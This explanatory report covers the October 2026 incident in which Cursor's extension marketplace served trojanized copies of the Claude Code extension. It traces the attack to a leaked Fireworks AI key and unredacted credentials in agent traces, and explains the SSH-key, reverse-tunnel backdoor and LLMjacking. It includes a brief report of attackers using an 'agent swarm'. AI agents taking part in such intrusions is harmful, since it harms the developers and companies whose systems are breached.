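# The malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October and November 2026

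## Cursor, its extension marketplace and the Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, an attacker used the code editor Cursor to send malware to some of the developers who use it. For about 11 hours, Cursor's extension marketplace, from which the editor downloads add-ons, served tampered copies of the Claude Code extension, made by the AI company Anthropic. The tampered copies tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get back into the computer later. Cursor's *Security notice*, dated the same day, lists the start as about 2:27 a.m. and the end as about 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. After two weeks of investigation, Cursor reported in *An update on our recent security incident*, dated November 13, that at most 5,000 users had potentially received a malicious copy, and that the attack had begun with an access key it had issued to a supplier, Fireworks AI. Cursor's account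 does not name the attacker.

Cursor makes the editor and runs the marketplace. Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models and Claude Code, a coding agent which reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands on its user's instructions. Anthropic did not publish the malicious copies of the extension. Fireworks AI trains and runs AI models for other companies, and did so for Cursor. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, runs Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor takes its extensions. Security researchers outside these companies analysed the malicious code, and Cursor hired forensics experts for its own investigation.

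### Cursor and its owner

Cursor is a code editor, a program in which developers write, search and test code. Its selling point is a built-in AI agent that can take a change described in plain language and make it across as many files as necessary. Cursor launched in 2023, according to Verdict, and is made by Anysphere, a San Francisco startup.

Anysphere belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also has a large AI business. In April 2026, SpaceX said it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). SpaceX chose to buy, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that the purchase took effect on August 14, which SpaceX confirmed in a regulatory filing. Cursor had been a SpaceX company for just under eleven weeks on the day of the attack.

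Cursor's November update lists "all other SpaceX SI products" among the things the attack did not touch. SpaceX SI is SpaceX's AI unit, and Cursor's team is part of it. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that Musk announced the unit's new name on October 4, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

On November 30, SpaceX renamed the Cursor desktop app Grok Build, after Grok, its family of models. The Next Web had noted in August that Cursor was keeping its name after the sale, and it did so for three and a half months. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that Anysphere still exists as a subsidiary and that, by SpaceX's account, the core of the app is unchanged. The attack and Cursor's two public statements about it came before the renaming, so the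 old name is the one to search for.

### Why developers run Claude Code inside a rival's editor

SpaceX bought Cursor partly to gain ground on Anthropic and OpenAI, yet an Anthropic product was popular enough among Cursor's users to make good bait. Despite the rivalry, Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX close to $45 billion for computing power, according to The Next Web. Cursor also offers models from several outside companies, including Anthropic, and Ehsan writes that developers liked Cursor partly because it didn't seem tied to any one model.

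A Cursor user can work with Claude in two ways. One is to pick Claude from the list of models and use it through Cursor's own agent. The other is to install the Claude Code extension, which puts Anthropic's agent in a panel of the editor and shows its proposed edits next to the existing code. The underlying model may be the same in both cases, but the harness differs. A harness is the software around a model that controls which files it is given, which tools it can call and how it recovers from a failed step. Harnesses matter to users, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, attributes Cursor's popularity to its harness. Someone may well like Cursor as an editor and still prefer Anthropic's harness for longer jobs.

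Anthropic's paid subscriptions include Claude Code, so a subscriber can use it inside Cursor without also paying Cursor for the same model. The extension also works in VS Code and most editors derived from it, so a team whose members use different editors can settle on one agent.

Developers who use models through Cursor also risk losing access to them. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the end date. Ehsan cites reports, which SpaceX has not confirmed, that OpenAI then extended access temporarily, with no end date. Anthropic made no such announcement about Claude. But a developer who subscribed to an agent directly from the model's maker did not depend on Cursor's supply contracts, which was a practical advantage in the autumn of 2026.

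### What an extension may read and run

An extension is a program that runs inside the editor and adds a feature, such as support for a programming language, a colour scheme, a database browser or a coding agent. It comes as a single VSIX file, which is a zip archive containing the extension's code and a description of it. Every extension has a two-part name made up of the publisher and the product, so Anthropic's Claude Code extension is anthropic.claude-code.

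Once the editor has unpacked the VSIX, it runs the code with its own permissions, which are those of the user who started it. A phone app has to ask before it can read the contacts or switch on the microphone, but extensions in VS Code and editors derived from it don't have to ask for such access. Even an extension that only changes colours can technically read every file its user can read, start other programs and send data anywhere on the internet. On a developer's computer, those files tend to include unpublished source code and credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. OffSeq's *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions*, a threat summary from January 2026, lists both as things a malicious extension can steal.

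An extension cannot do anything its user cannot do, and on most computers some changes to the system need an administrator's approval. This limit does not apply if the user started the editor as an administrator, but few people do that. The limit mattered a great deal on October 29.

A coding agent is also a particularly good disguise for malware, because agents like Claude Code routinely open network connections and run shell commands. A security team or its monitoring software might notice if a colour scheme extension began doing the same.

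By default, the editor checks the marketplace for newer versions of installed extensions and installs them without asking each time. This is a sensible default for ordinary security, since fixes reach people who would never have looked for them. It also means that a developer who decided once, perhaps a year ago, to trust Anthropic's extension has in effect agreed to run whatever the marketplace later delivers under that name. The malicious copy that Cursor described in its first notice was numbered 2.1.313, and a last figure that high suggests that Claude Code has very frequent small releases, so another update on a Thursday morning would probably not have seemed unusual.

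### Where Cursor's extensions come from

Cursor's developers based their editor on VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor. Microsoft publishes the core of VS Code as open-source code, which anyone may copy, change and redistribute. A product developed from such a copy is called a fork. OffSeq lists Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae as AI-powered forks of VS Code. Because a fork inherits the editor's inner workings, an extension for VS Code will generally run in Cursor without changes. Tens of thousands of extensions exist, more than the developers of a new editor could produce alone.

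The open licence covers the editor's code but not Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code extensions. The marketplace's terms of use allow only Microsoft's Visual Studio family of products to install from it. Forks therefore usually get their extensions from Open VSX, a registry run by the Eclipse Foundation and open to any editor. Publishers who want to reach users of the forks also upload their packages there.

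Many extensions in Microsoft's marketplace are never published to Open VSX. Forks of VS Code inherited its list of extensions to recommend in given situations, and some of those were not in Open VSX, so anyone could claim their names there. Researchers at the security company Koi claimed several and uploaded placeholder packages. OffSeq reports that these quickly drew hundreds of installs from developers who trusted the editor's suggestion. The makers of the affected forks then stopped recommending extensions missing from Open VSX, and the Eclipse Foundation added safeguards to the registry. OffSeq also advises companies to prefer Microsoft's marketplace to Open VSX, but Cursor users cannot do this without breaking Microsoft's terms.

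Koi's experiment exposed a weakness at the registry: the wrong person could publish under a trusted-looking name. The October attack went around the registry altogether. Cursor's editor does not fetch packages from Open VSX directly. It asks Cursor's extension marketplace, which takes its packages from Open VSX and keeps stored copies of them in a cache. An extension from Anthropic thus passes through several hands:

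1. Anthropic builds the VSIX and uploads it to Open VSX.
2. Cursor's extension marketplace takes the package from Open VSX and stores a copy in its cache.
3. A user's editor asks Cursor's marketplace for the extension, or for an update to it, and receives the stored copy.

A caching layer like this makes downloads faster, keeps them working when the registry is down, and lets the company block packages it considers dangerous. It also adds a place where someone can alter a package after its publisher has released it. Any checks the Eclipse Foundation makes at Open VSX cannot protect a copy that has already left the registry. The attacker put the tampered packages directly into Cursor's cache, and Cursor states that Open VSX never held the malware.

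The extension marketplace is easily confused with the Cursor Marketplace, a separate service that offers plugins for Cursor's own agent. According to Cursor, the attack did not affect those plugins.

### SSH keys and reverse tunnels

The backdoor in the tampered copies relied on SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to log in to one computer from another over a network. SSH is a legitimate tool that developers use every day.

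Suppose a developer has a laptop at home and a desktop computer at the office, and wants to work on the desktop from the laptop. On the laptop she generates a key pair, two short files that belong together mathematically. The private key stays on the laptop. The public key is a single line of text with a label at the end, and she can show it to anyone. She copies that line into a file on the desktop named `authorized_keys`, which sits in a folder of her own account. The desktop must also run an SSH service, a background program that listens for incoming connections, normally on port 22. (A port is a number that tells a computer which of its programs a connection is for.)

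When the laptop connects, it sends the public key, and the desktop looks for that key in `authorized_keys`. If it's there, the laptop uses its private key to sign some data unique to this connection. The desktop checks the signature against the public key and, if they match, lets her in without her typing her account password.

All of this is safe as long as nobody else can write to `authorized_keys`. Adding a public key to that file lets the holder of the matching private key log in to the account. Changing the password does not revoke this access, because the key works without the password. Since the user owns the file, any program that runs with the user's permissions, including an editor extension, can add a key to it.

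The extra line has little effect on its own. Macs and Windows PCs normally come with the SSH service switched off, and switching it on takes administrator rights. Most computers are also hard to reach from outside. A home router shares one public internet address among all the devices in the house, so when an unsolicited connection arrives, the router has no device to send it to and drops it. Company firewalls have explicit rules that block such connections. Outgoing connections are usually allowed because people need them to open web pages.

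A reverse tunnel uses that difference. Suppose the office firewall blocks our developer's laptop from connecting to her desktop. Before going home, she opens an outgoing SSH connection from the desktop to a server she rents on the internet. She configures it so that the server listens on a spare port, such as 2222, and forwards anything that arrives there through the same connection to port 22 on the desktop. That evening she connects from the laptop to port 2222 on the server and reaches the SSH service on her desktop. The firewall has handled only one outgoing connection, of a kind that developers make all the time.

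In the attack, the example's server is the attacker's, and the desktop is the computer of someone whose editor has just updated the Claude Code extension. According to Cursor, the malicious code tried to carry out the same steps: adding the attacker's public key to `authorized_keys`, switching on the SSH service and opening a reverse tunnel to the attacker's server. The attacker can log in this way only if all three succeed. If the SSH service stays off, for example, the tunnel ends at a port where nothing is listening.

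## How a key held by Fireworks AI opened Cursor's internal tools

The attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI to open a collection of old training data. According to Cursor, credentials in that collection let the attacker into the company's internal systems, and data stolen from those systems contained the credential the attacker needed to put tampered packages into Cursor's marketplace cache.

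### The key and the storage bucket

A company that trains a model for a customer, as Fireworks did for Cursor, usually needs the customer's data. Cursor shared some of its data through a storage bucket, which is file storage rented from a cloud provider. Programs open a bucket with an access key, a string of characters that works much like a username and password combined. Anyone who gets the key has the same access as Fireworks.

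Cursor describes the bucket as read-only. Someone with the key could copy the files but couldn't change or delete them, so the attacker couldn't add bad examples to data that might be used to train a future model. This is the right restriction for a supplier that only needs to read the files. Cursor reports that Fireworks exposed the key and that the attacker used it to copy data out of the bucket. It doesn't say when the leak or the copying happened, or where Fireworks had kept the key.

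### Working credentials in old agent traces

The bucket contained agent traces, which are records of sessions with a coding agent. A trace can include what the user typed, the code the agent read, the commands it ran and their output. Traces are valuable for training because they contain real requests from working developers and the agent's attempts to carry them out.

Most of these traces dated from 2025, and they came from sessions with Privacy Mode off. Privacy Mode is a setting that keeps a user's prompts and code out of model training. According to Cursor, the attack didn't expose the prompts or code of people who used Privacy Mode, and the leaked traces belonged to a very small share of its other users.

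A few of the traces contained credentials. Cursor writes that these "had not been redacted", which suggests that it normally removed secrets before sharing a session, though it doesn't describe how.

Secrets get into agent sessions easily. A developer might paste a database password into the prompt so that the agent can run a query. She might ask why a program fails to connect, and the agent might open the configuration file that contains the password. Or the agent might run a command whose output includes a key, and she never notices because she reads only the agent's summary. Automatic redaction catches some of these secrets because many services start their keys with a fixed prefix that a filter can recognise, but a password that somebody made up may look like any other word.

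Read-only access was enough because the files in the bucket contained passwords for other services, and anyone who could read a password could use it. The age of the traces gave little protection, since many API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service, have no expiry date. A key that a developer pasted into a session in the spring of 2025 may well still work in the autumn of 2026 unless somebody has revoked it. People revoke keys when they learn of a leak, and a developer who had once shown a key to a coding agent had no particular reason to suspect one.

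Some of the credentials clearly still worked, since the attacker used them to gain further access. The working ones weren't necessarily old, because traces "mostly from 2025" could include some newer ones.

Thieves can quickly find out which stolen keys work. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), by Read and McCarthy at the security company Wiz, traces the misuse of two keys that leaked in a breach at an unnamed AI platform. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone made a test call with each key, as part of a one-minute sweep through stolen keys from several organisations. For the next few days, a small program made between 14 and 120 calls a day with each key, apparently just to check that it still worked. Those keys gave access to AI models, but a thief can test a password for a help desk or a code host in much the same way.

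### What the attacker reached inside Cursor

The credentials from the traces got the attacker into several outside services that Cursor uses. Cursor calls them SaaS tools, short for software as a service, meaning programs that another company runs and its customers use over the internet. It doesn't name them, but it does list what the attacker accessed there:

- some archived repositories of Cursor's source code, none of it in production use, with business contact information in some of them
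- emails, along with a limited amount of data from customer support
- figures on how people used Cursor's products, and contact details
- short summaries of some conversations with coding agents
- some credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team

The credentials came from users' coding sessions. The most likely reason they opened Cursor's own tools is that some of the traces were from Cursor's employees, who presumably use Cursor to develop Cursor. Cursor has not confirmed this. It writes that the attacker reached the tools "starting with those credentials", so the attacker may also have found passwords in one tool and used them to open another.

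Cursor keeps the code it ships in a separate hosting system, which it says the attacker never accessed, so the theft of source code is less alarming than it sounds. Old repositories can still help an intruder, because they show how a company names and connects its systems and sometimes contain forgotten keys.

The credentials from the support team's files were probably worse for customers. People asking for help paste log files and settings into their messages, much as they would into an agent's prompt, so Cursor had a second archive containing other people's secrets. Those keys may give access to a customer's own systems or to an account with another company, and Cursor can't revoke them. The credential for the marketplace cache also came from the internal data, though Cursor doesn't say from which tool.

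### The two intrusions at Fireworks

Greig (2026) reports in The Record's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks was founded in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. It disclosed two intrusions in October.

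On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. It published its first bulletin on October 9, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer David (2026), summarises the bulletin. The intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Evaluation jobs are automated tests of a model's performance, and environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts. Customers had stored API keys and tokens there as secrets, so the intruder obtained credentials for services outside Fireworks. At that point Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests customers send to running models and the answers they get back).

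Fireworks hired Unit 42, the breach investigation team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. By November 9, the inquiry had found that the early October intrusion also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers, so the intruder didn't get those.

The same update disclosed the other intrusion. On October 23 an attacker broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder used that provider to reach the machines and ran what Fireworks calls an "unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data. Fireworks doesn't explain what the workload did. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Yang reports that Fireworks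 detected the intrusion the same day, and that since October 25 it has seen no further successful break-in to the systems its customers use.

Fireworks attributes the early October intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group, which Greig calls well known but doesn't name. Accounts differ on whether Fireworks also linked the group to the October 24 incident. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) says Fireworks linked "the attacks", in the plural, to the group. Claims Journal reports that the evidence concerned the early October incident and that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible for the later one. Claims Journal's narrower account is safer because it explicitly separates the two incidents. Bot Mutiny notes that it could not check Fireworks' attribution. Fireworks also hasn't said how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials.

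### LLMjacking

According to Fireworks, the group sells stolen access to AI models. This is usually called LLMjacking, after LLM, or large language model. The thief needs only a stolen key, because the model's provider answers any request that comes with a valid key and bills the key's owner. The thief can then sell the access for less than the official price and still make a profit.

LLMjacking is named after cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but it can cost the victim far more in a short time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 with Google's incident responders at Mandiant, draws on several cases from this year. Greig reports that fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Unit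 42, which uses the term "token jacking", says this is possible because many AI services let a customer's use grow without limit by default.

Thieves used one of the two keys that Read and McCarthy followed heavily after a quiet period of testing. Four days after the first test call, someone tried the key on models from a range of companies, one call per model, and nearly all the calls worked. The heavy use began a few hours later. Over thirty hours the thief made about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent models, and about 90% of them succeeded. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models. The calls stopped when the key's owner dealt with the leak.

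Fireworks itself appears to use the word "LLMjacking." Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) puts the word in quotation marks when reporting what Fireworks said about the group, and so does Bot Mutiny, which read the November 9 update in full. Neither quotes the whole sentence, so its exact wording is slightly uncertain. Greig adds that Fireworks described its breaches as part of the larger string of attacks that Google had written about.

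Read and McCarthy count at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, with Fireworks the earliest, and they had added three more by November 3. According to the public reports, the attackers were looking for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models, which matches what Fireworks found on October 6. Fireworks and two of the other companies also reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents working on the attack at once. But Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or shared piece of software behind all the incidents, and similar methods don't prove that one group carried them out.

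### What Uber and Notion lost

At least two other Fireworks customers, the ride-hailing company Uber and the workspace app maker Notion, have traced incidents of their own to it.

Uber's case is closer to Cursor's. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and on October 7 an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, as David reports. Uber's alerts never went off, possibly because an attacker with valid credentials can look much like the supplier doing its normal work. Fireworks had found the misuse of its credentials and begun containing it on October 6, but too late or not widely enough to protect Uber. It warned Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut its data connections.

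The first published counts of affected drivers were far too low. Notices in three states totaled 7,870 people by Bot Mutiny's arithmetic. A few days later, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) put the figure above 149,000. Uber has found no misuse of the data so far, according to Bureau of AI, and is offering the drivers free credit monitoring.

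Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which are published for anyone to use, inside its product. It also used Fireworks to sort conversations with Notion's AI assistant into categories for Insights, a feature that showed customers how they were using AI. The stolen data included chat transcripts for Insights. Notion (2026) says that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that, for the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts were not labeled with their author or workspace.

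Fireworks took several days to establish which of Notion's data the attackers had accessed. On November 2 it told Notion that they had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6 Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all, and it confirmed the final dataset on November 8. Notion wrote to the affected customers the following day.

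Notion had not expected Fireworks to have the transcripts. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), citing Notion's help page, reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data. But Notion learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". (An endpoint is an address to which a program sends its requests.) Fireworks maintains that its inference service keeps no data by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers, according to 杨. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Notion's endpoints fell outside the default. Cursor, by contrast, had chosen to store its traces and share them.

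Neither Uber nor Notion has reported that the attacker used the stolen data to get into its systems. Licence records don't contain passwords, but chat transcripts can, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into its assistant. The transcripts did not include the results of tool calls, where file contents and command output usually appear in an agent's record. A coding agent's trace may well include those results, which makes it a more likely place to find a forgotten key.

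### Which intrusion exposed Cursor's key, and who used it

No public source shows which of the two intrusions exposed Cursor's key. Cursor attributes the exposure to Fireworks and links to the page listing all of Fireworks' security bulletins. David compared the statements of Fireworks, Uber, Cursor and Notion and found nothing to confirm that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

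There is some reason to suspect that the bucket's access key was stolen in the early October intrusion. That intrusion yielded keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks, and the bucket key was the same kind of credential. Uber's data was stolen the same way within a day. A theft in early October would also have given the attacker about three weeks to read the traces, try the credentials and work through Cursor's tools before October 29.

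The attacker could also have taken the key in the October 24 intrusion. Development machines at a company that trains models are likely to hold keys to customers' training data. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) connects Notion's loss with this later intrusion, so it reached at least some customers' data. The attacker would then have had only five days to get from the key to the marketplace cache, which is quick but plausible, since thieves test stolen keys within half an hour. The early October intrusion still seems somewhat more likely, though a single dated log entry from either company could change that.

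Fireworks warned Uber on October 9 and Notion on November 2, but Cursor doesn't say when Fireworks first warned it. Cursor says it deactivated the key after its monitoring systems detected unauthorised activity. If Fireworks did send an earlier warning, it evidently didn't lead Cursor to revoke the key in time.

It is also uncertain whether the people who broke into Fireworks were the ones who attacked Cursor's users. Cursor refers to "the attacker" throughout, from the theft of the key to the malicious extension, but offers no evidence that one person or group did everything. Fireworks' attribution covers only the break-in at Fireworks.

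The motive attributed to the group doesn't settle the matter. A gang that resells access to AI models has no obvious need for a lasting backdoor on thousands of developers' computers. But those computers are full of API keys, many of them for AI models, and a backdoor could let the gang collect more access to sell. Someone who never accessed Fireworks' systems could also have bought Cursor's key, or the credentials from the traces. Greig reports that Google's researchers found some LLMjacking groups now specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others who make money from it.

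### Cursor's account and Fireworks' response

Fireworks doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Cursor's account. Three days before Cursor published it, a Fireworks spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was working with its customers to manage the incident, "including Notion, Cursor and others", as Claims Journal reports. This confirms that Fireworks was working with Cursor, but not that it had exposed Cursor's key. When TechCrunch asked about the breaches, a Fireworks spokesperson confirmed unauthorised access to some systems but didn't answer its other questions, according to Bot Mutiny.

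Fireworks' published account is compatible with Cursor's. Fireworks reports no impact on its inference service or on its main training product, the Training SDK, and Cursor doesn't claim otherwise. The traces came from storage that Cursor had set up for sharing data, so the attacker could copy them without using any of Fireworks' products.

Cursor writes that the incident "started at Fireworks", but also acknowledges that it involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". That is fair, because Cursor had no control over how Fireworks guarded the key, but it did decide what to put in the bucket. If the traces had contained no working credentials, the stolen key would have given the attacker some old coding sessions but no way into Cursor's internal tools. Cursor has since stopped using Fireworks.

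## How the malicious copies reached users' editors

The attacker put the tampered packages into Cursor's marketplace cache, near the end of an extension's route from Anthropic to a developer's computer. Cursor said nothing earlier on the route was compromised. But the editor showed the malware under Anthropic's name, and some early reports blamed a breach at Anthropic.

### The normal route of an update

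The Claude Code extension includes a compiled program that runs on only one combination of operating system and processor, so Anthropic builds a separate package for each combination. The package for recent Macs is labeled darwin-arm64, after Darwin, the core of macOS, and arm64, the type of processor Apple now uses. The package for most Windows PCs is labeled win32-x64. Anthropic uploads each release to Open VSX and to Microsoft's marketplace, which serves people who use VS Code itself.

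Open VSX checks packages as they come in. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic scanning at publication for malicious code and for secrets that publishers left in by mistake. The foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* also lists impersonation, using a name that could pass for another publisher's, among the problems the foundation wants to catch before release.

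Cursor's marketplace then lists the new version and keeps a copy of the package in its cache. The listing and the package seem to reach the editor separately. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Extension published recently on Open VSX will not install in IDE*, a developer says they published an extension to Open VSX and saw it appear in Cursor's list, but the editor hung when they tried to install it. The extension worked when they downloaded the file and added it by hand. An attacker who can change the stored packages may therefore not need to change the listing.

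Users also see a "verified" mark next to some publishers, which Cursor awards itself. *Extension publisher verified on OpenVSX not showing as such in Cursor* describes how the software company SonarSource had the mark on Open VSX, while Cursor warned users that the publisher was not verified. In *Extension Verification*, forum user vida_xie (2026) applied for the mark by supplying a link to the publisher's Open VSX page and a screenshot of the publisher's website linking back to it. A Cursor employee added the mark later that day. The procedure establishes the publisher's identity, but not whether the publisher made a particular package.

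When an update is due, the editor requests the package for its operating system and processor, unpacks it into a folder and loads the code.

### Where the attacker cut in

By October 29, the attacker had a credential from data stolen from Cursor's internal systems. The credential let the attacker place files directly on the cache, so they didn't need Anthropic's publishing account or a package that could pass Open VSX's scan. When an editor requested certain versions of the Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace, the marketplace sent the tampered copy it had stored.

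The malicious copies were almost identical to the genuine extension. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) compared one with the normal release and found that only `extension.js` differed. The attacker had inserted 66 lines before Anthropic's code in that file. The compiled program in the package was Anthropic's own. Claude Code would still have started and worked as usual, with the right name, publisher and version number.

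Genuine packages with the same version number also existed. Phorion, a security company that makes monitoring software for Macs, published one of the first analyses, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026). Hall reports that version 2.1.313 was also withdrawn from Microsoft's marketplace and from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Hall attributes those withdrawals to Cursor, but Cursor doesn't control Anthropic's packages in other companies' registries, so Anthropic or the registries more likely withdrew them. Such withdrawals are a normal precaution and don't mean that those packages were malicious.

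The version number alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a computer received the malware. A developer who installed 2.1.313 in VS Code from Microsoft's marketplace got Anthropic's software, but one who installed it in Cursor the same morning may have got the attacker's. Cursor's instructions therefore specify the marketplace and the hours as well as the version.

### The exposure window and automatic updates

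Cursor served the tampered copies from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time (09:27 to 20:35 UTC). The attack began in the middle of the night at Cursor's headquarters and covered most of the working day in western Europe and New York. Cursor gives one window for all the tampered packages and doesn't say when each one appeared.

During those hours, many users could have received the malware through automatic updates, without doing anything. Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, pointed out in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) that the malicious version was gone quickly, but that anyone with automatic updates on could have picked it up. Users can turn these updates off in Cursor's settings, Phorion's chief technology officer told Ars Technica, according to the anoni.net community's *A backdoored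 extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The attacker's code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so users did not have to start a conversation with Claude.

Automatic updating didn't deliver the tampered package to everyone who had the extension. An editor that was closed all day didn't request updates. An editor looks for a version number higher than the installed one, so a developer who already had the genuine 2.1.313 would normally not have received the tampered package with the same number. People who installed the extension for the first time that day were exposed whatever their update setting.

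Anthropic published a clean version, 2.1.314, several hours after the malicious copies went up, according to an independent security researcher quoted by Ars Technica. The Hacker News found it on both Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace by October 30. Because its version number was higher, editors with automatic updates would install it without their users having to uninstall anything. It replaced the tampered extension but did not remove anything the malware had already added elsewhere on the computer. The Hacker News mentions the release alongside the malware's removal but does not establish that Anthropic made it in response. Anthropic releases Claude Code often, so 2.1.314 may have been a routine update that happened to come at the right time.

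### From one affected version to two

Cursor named only version 2.1.313 in its first notice and said it had no evidence that other versions were affected. It revised the notice at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time on October 30, about 22 hours after removing the malicious copies. *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the revised notice, names both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, each for Windows and macOS.

Both editions identify the tampered packages by their hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, so a security team can search its computers for a known malicious file without opening every package. The table gives the first eight characters of each hash.

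| Tampered package | First notice | Revised notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.312 for macOS | not listed | fcbb327e |
| 2.1.312 for Windows | not listed | 3de17229 |
| 2.1.313 for macOS | 432ccdee | 80402fdc |
| 2.1.313 for Windows | 3de17229 | 6786ec90 |

The first notice listed the Windows hash under version 2.1.313, and the revised notice lists it under 2.1.312. Cursor had probably found a tampered copy of 2.1.312 by the time it wrote the first notice, and labelled it with the wrong version. The first notice's macOS hash is harder to explain because it doesn't appear in the revised notice. Cursor may have calculated it from a repackaged copy or made a mistake. A third tampered package for macOS is also possible, though nothing else in either notice suggests one.

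Someone running 2.1.312 could reasonably have concluded from the first notice that it didn't apply to them. A security team that searched only for the two original hashes would have missed three of the four packages in the revised list. Ars Technica, The Register and Phorion initially reported only 2.1.313, and Phorion added 2.1.312 on October 31.

Cursor's list has no packages for Linux or for older Macs with Intel processors, even though the malicious code includes instructions for Linux. The revised notice gives a single hash for the malicious code in all four packages, so the attacker probably wrote one piece of code for every system and inserted it into whichever packages they chose. Linux instructions in a Windows package would never run, so their presence doesn't show that Cursor served a malicious package to Linux users.

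### Early claims about the origin

On October 30, researchers outside Cursor had copies of the malicious package but no access to Cursor's server logs. They could work out in detail what the code did, but it was much harder to find out how the package had got into the marketplace, and their early accounts differed.

OpenSourceMalware, which collects reports of malicious open-source packages, wrote that the attacker had published version 2.1.313 to Open VSX and that its own sample came from there. It pointed out that an Anthropic employee owned the Open VSX listing, and wrote that it didn't know whether the employee's account or some other part of the publishing process had been compromised. The ownership record was evidence of who was allowed to publish the extension, but it couldn't show who had made this copy.

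The same post also warns that the origin of the analysed folder "is not established", and that a malicious sample doesn't prove a breach of Anthropic's official release. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the confident statement about Open VSX. A likely explanation is that the sample was an unpacked extension folder from a Cursor user's computer. Since Cursor normally takes its extensions from Open VSX, a researcher could easily assume that the malware came from there too.

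Phorion's first version also referred to Open VSX, but the company corrected this to Cursor's marketplace the same day. Hall still calls the incident a compromise of the "official" extension. This could mean that someone tampered with Anthropic's own release, or only that the malware appeared in the official extension's place. Phorion's chief technology officer told Ars Technica that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace. Hall's post analyzes the code closely but doesn't include an upload record or anything else that would identify the account.

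In *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), Socket, a company that checks open-source packages for malware, examined the registries' records alongside the early claims about distribution. The headline places the malware in Cursor's marketplace. Registry records are better evidence of how the malicious copies reached users than the malware itself, because they can include a release's upload time, publishing account and file hash. If the hash of the registry's copy differs from that of the malicious file, the two are different packages.

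The boldest claim came from an independent security researcher, who published a post that day titled "Anthropic hacked" and later updated it with Anthropic's response.

That response came from a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who posted on X. According to The Register, the employee wrote that the extension on Anthropic's official channels was fine, that only Cursor users were affected, and that nobody had compromised Anthropic's systems or its employees' laptops. The employee said an intruder had got into Cursor's marketplace and put an altered copy there, which was not Anthropic's work. Anthropic was in a good position to know what it had released, but readers had only the employee's word for the rest. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* notes that neither company had explained by November 2 how the malicious copy came to appear under Anthropic's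 verified name.

### How Cursor's November account answers them

On November 13, Cursor explained that the attacker had used a stolen Cursor credential to write to the cache. It said that Open VSX had never held the malware, that Anthropic had not published it, and that the attack didn't exploit a vulnerability in Anthropic's product.

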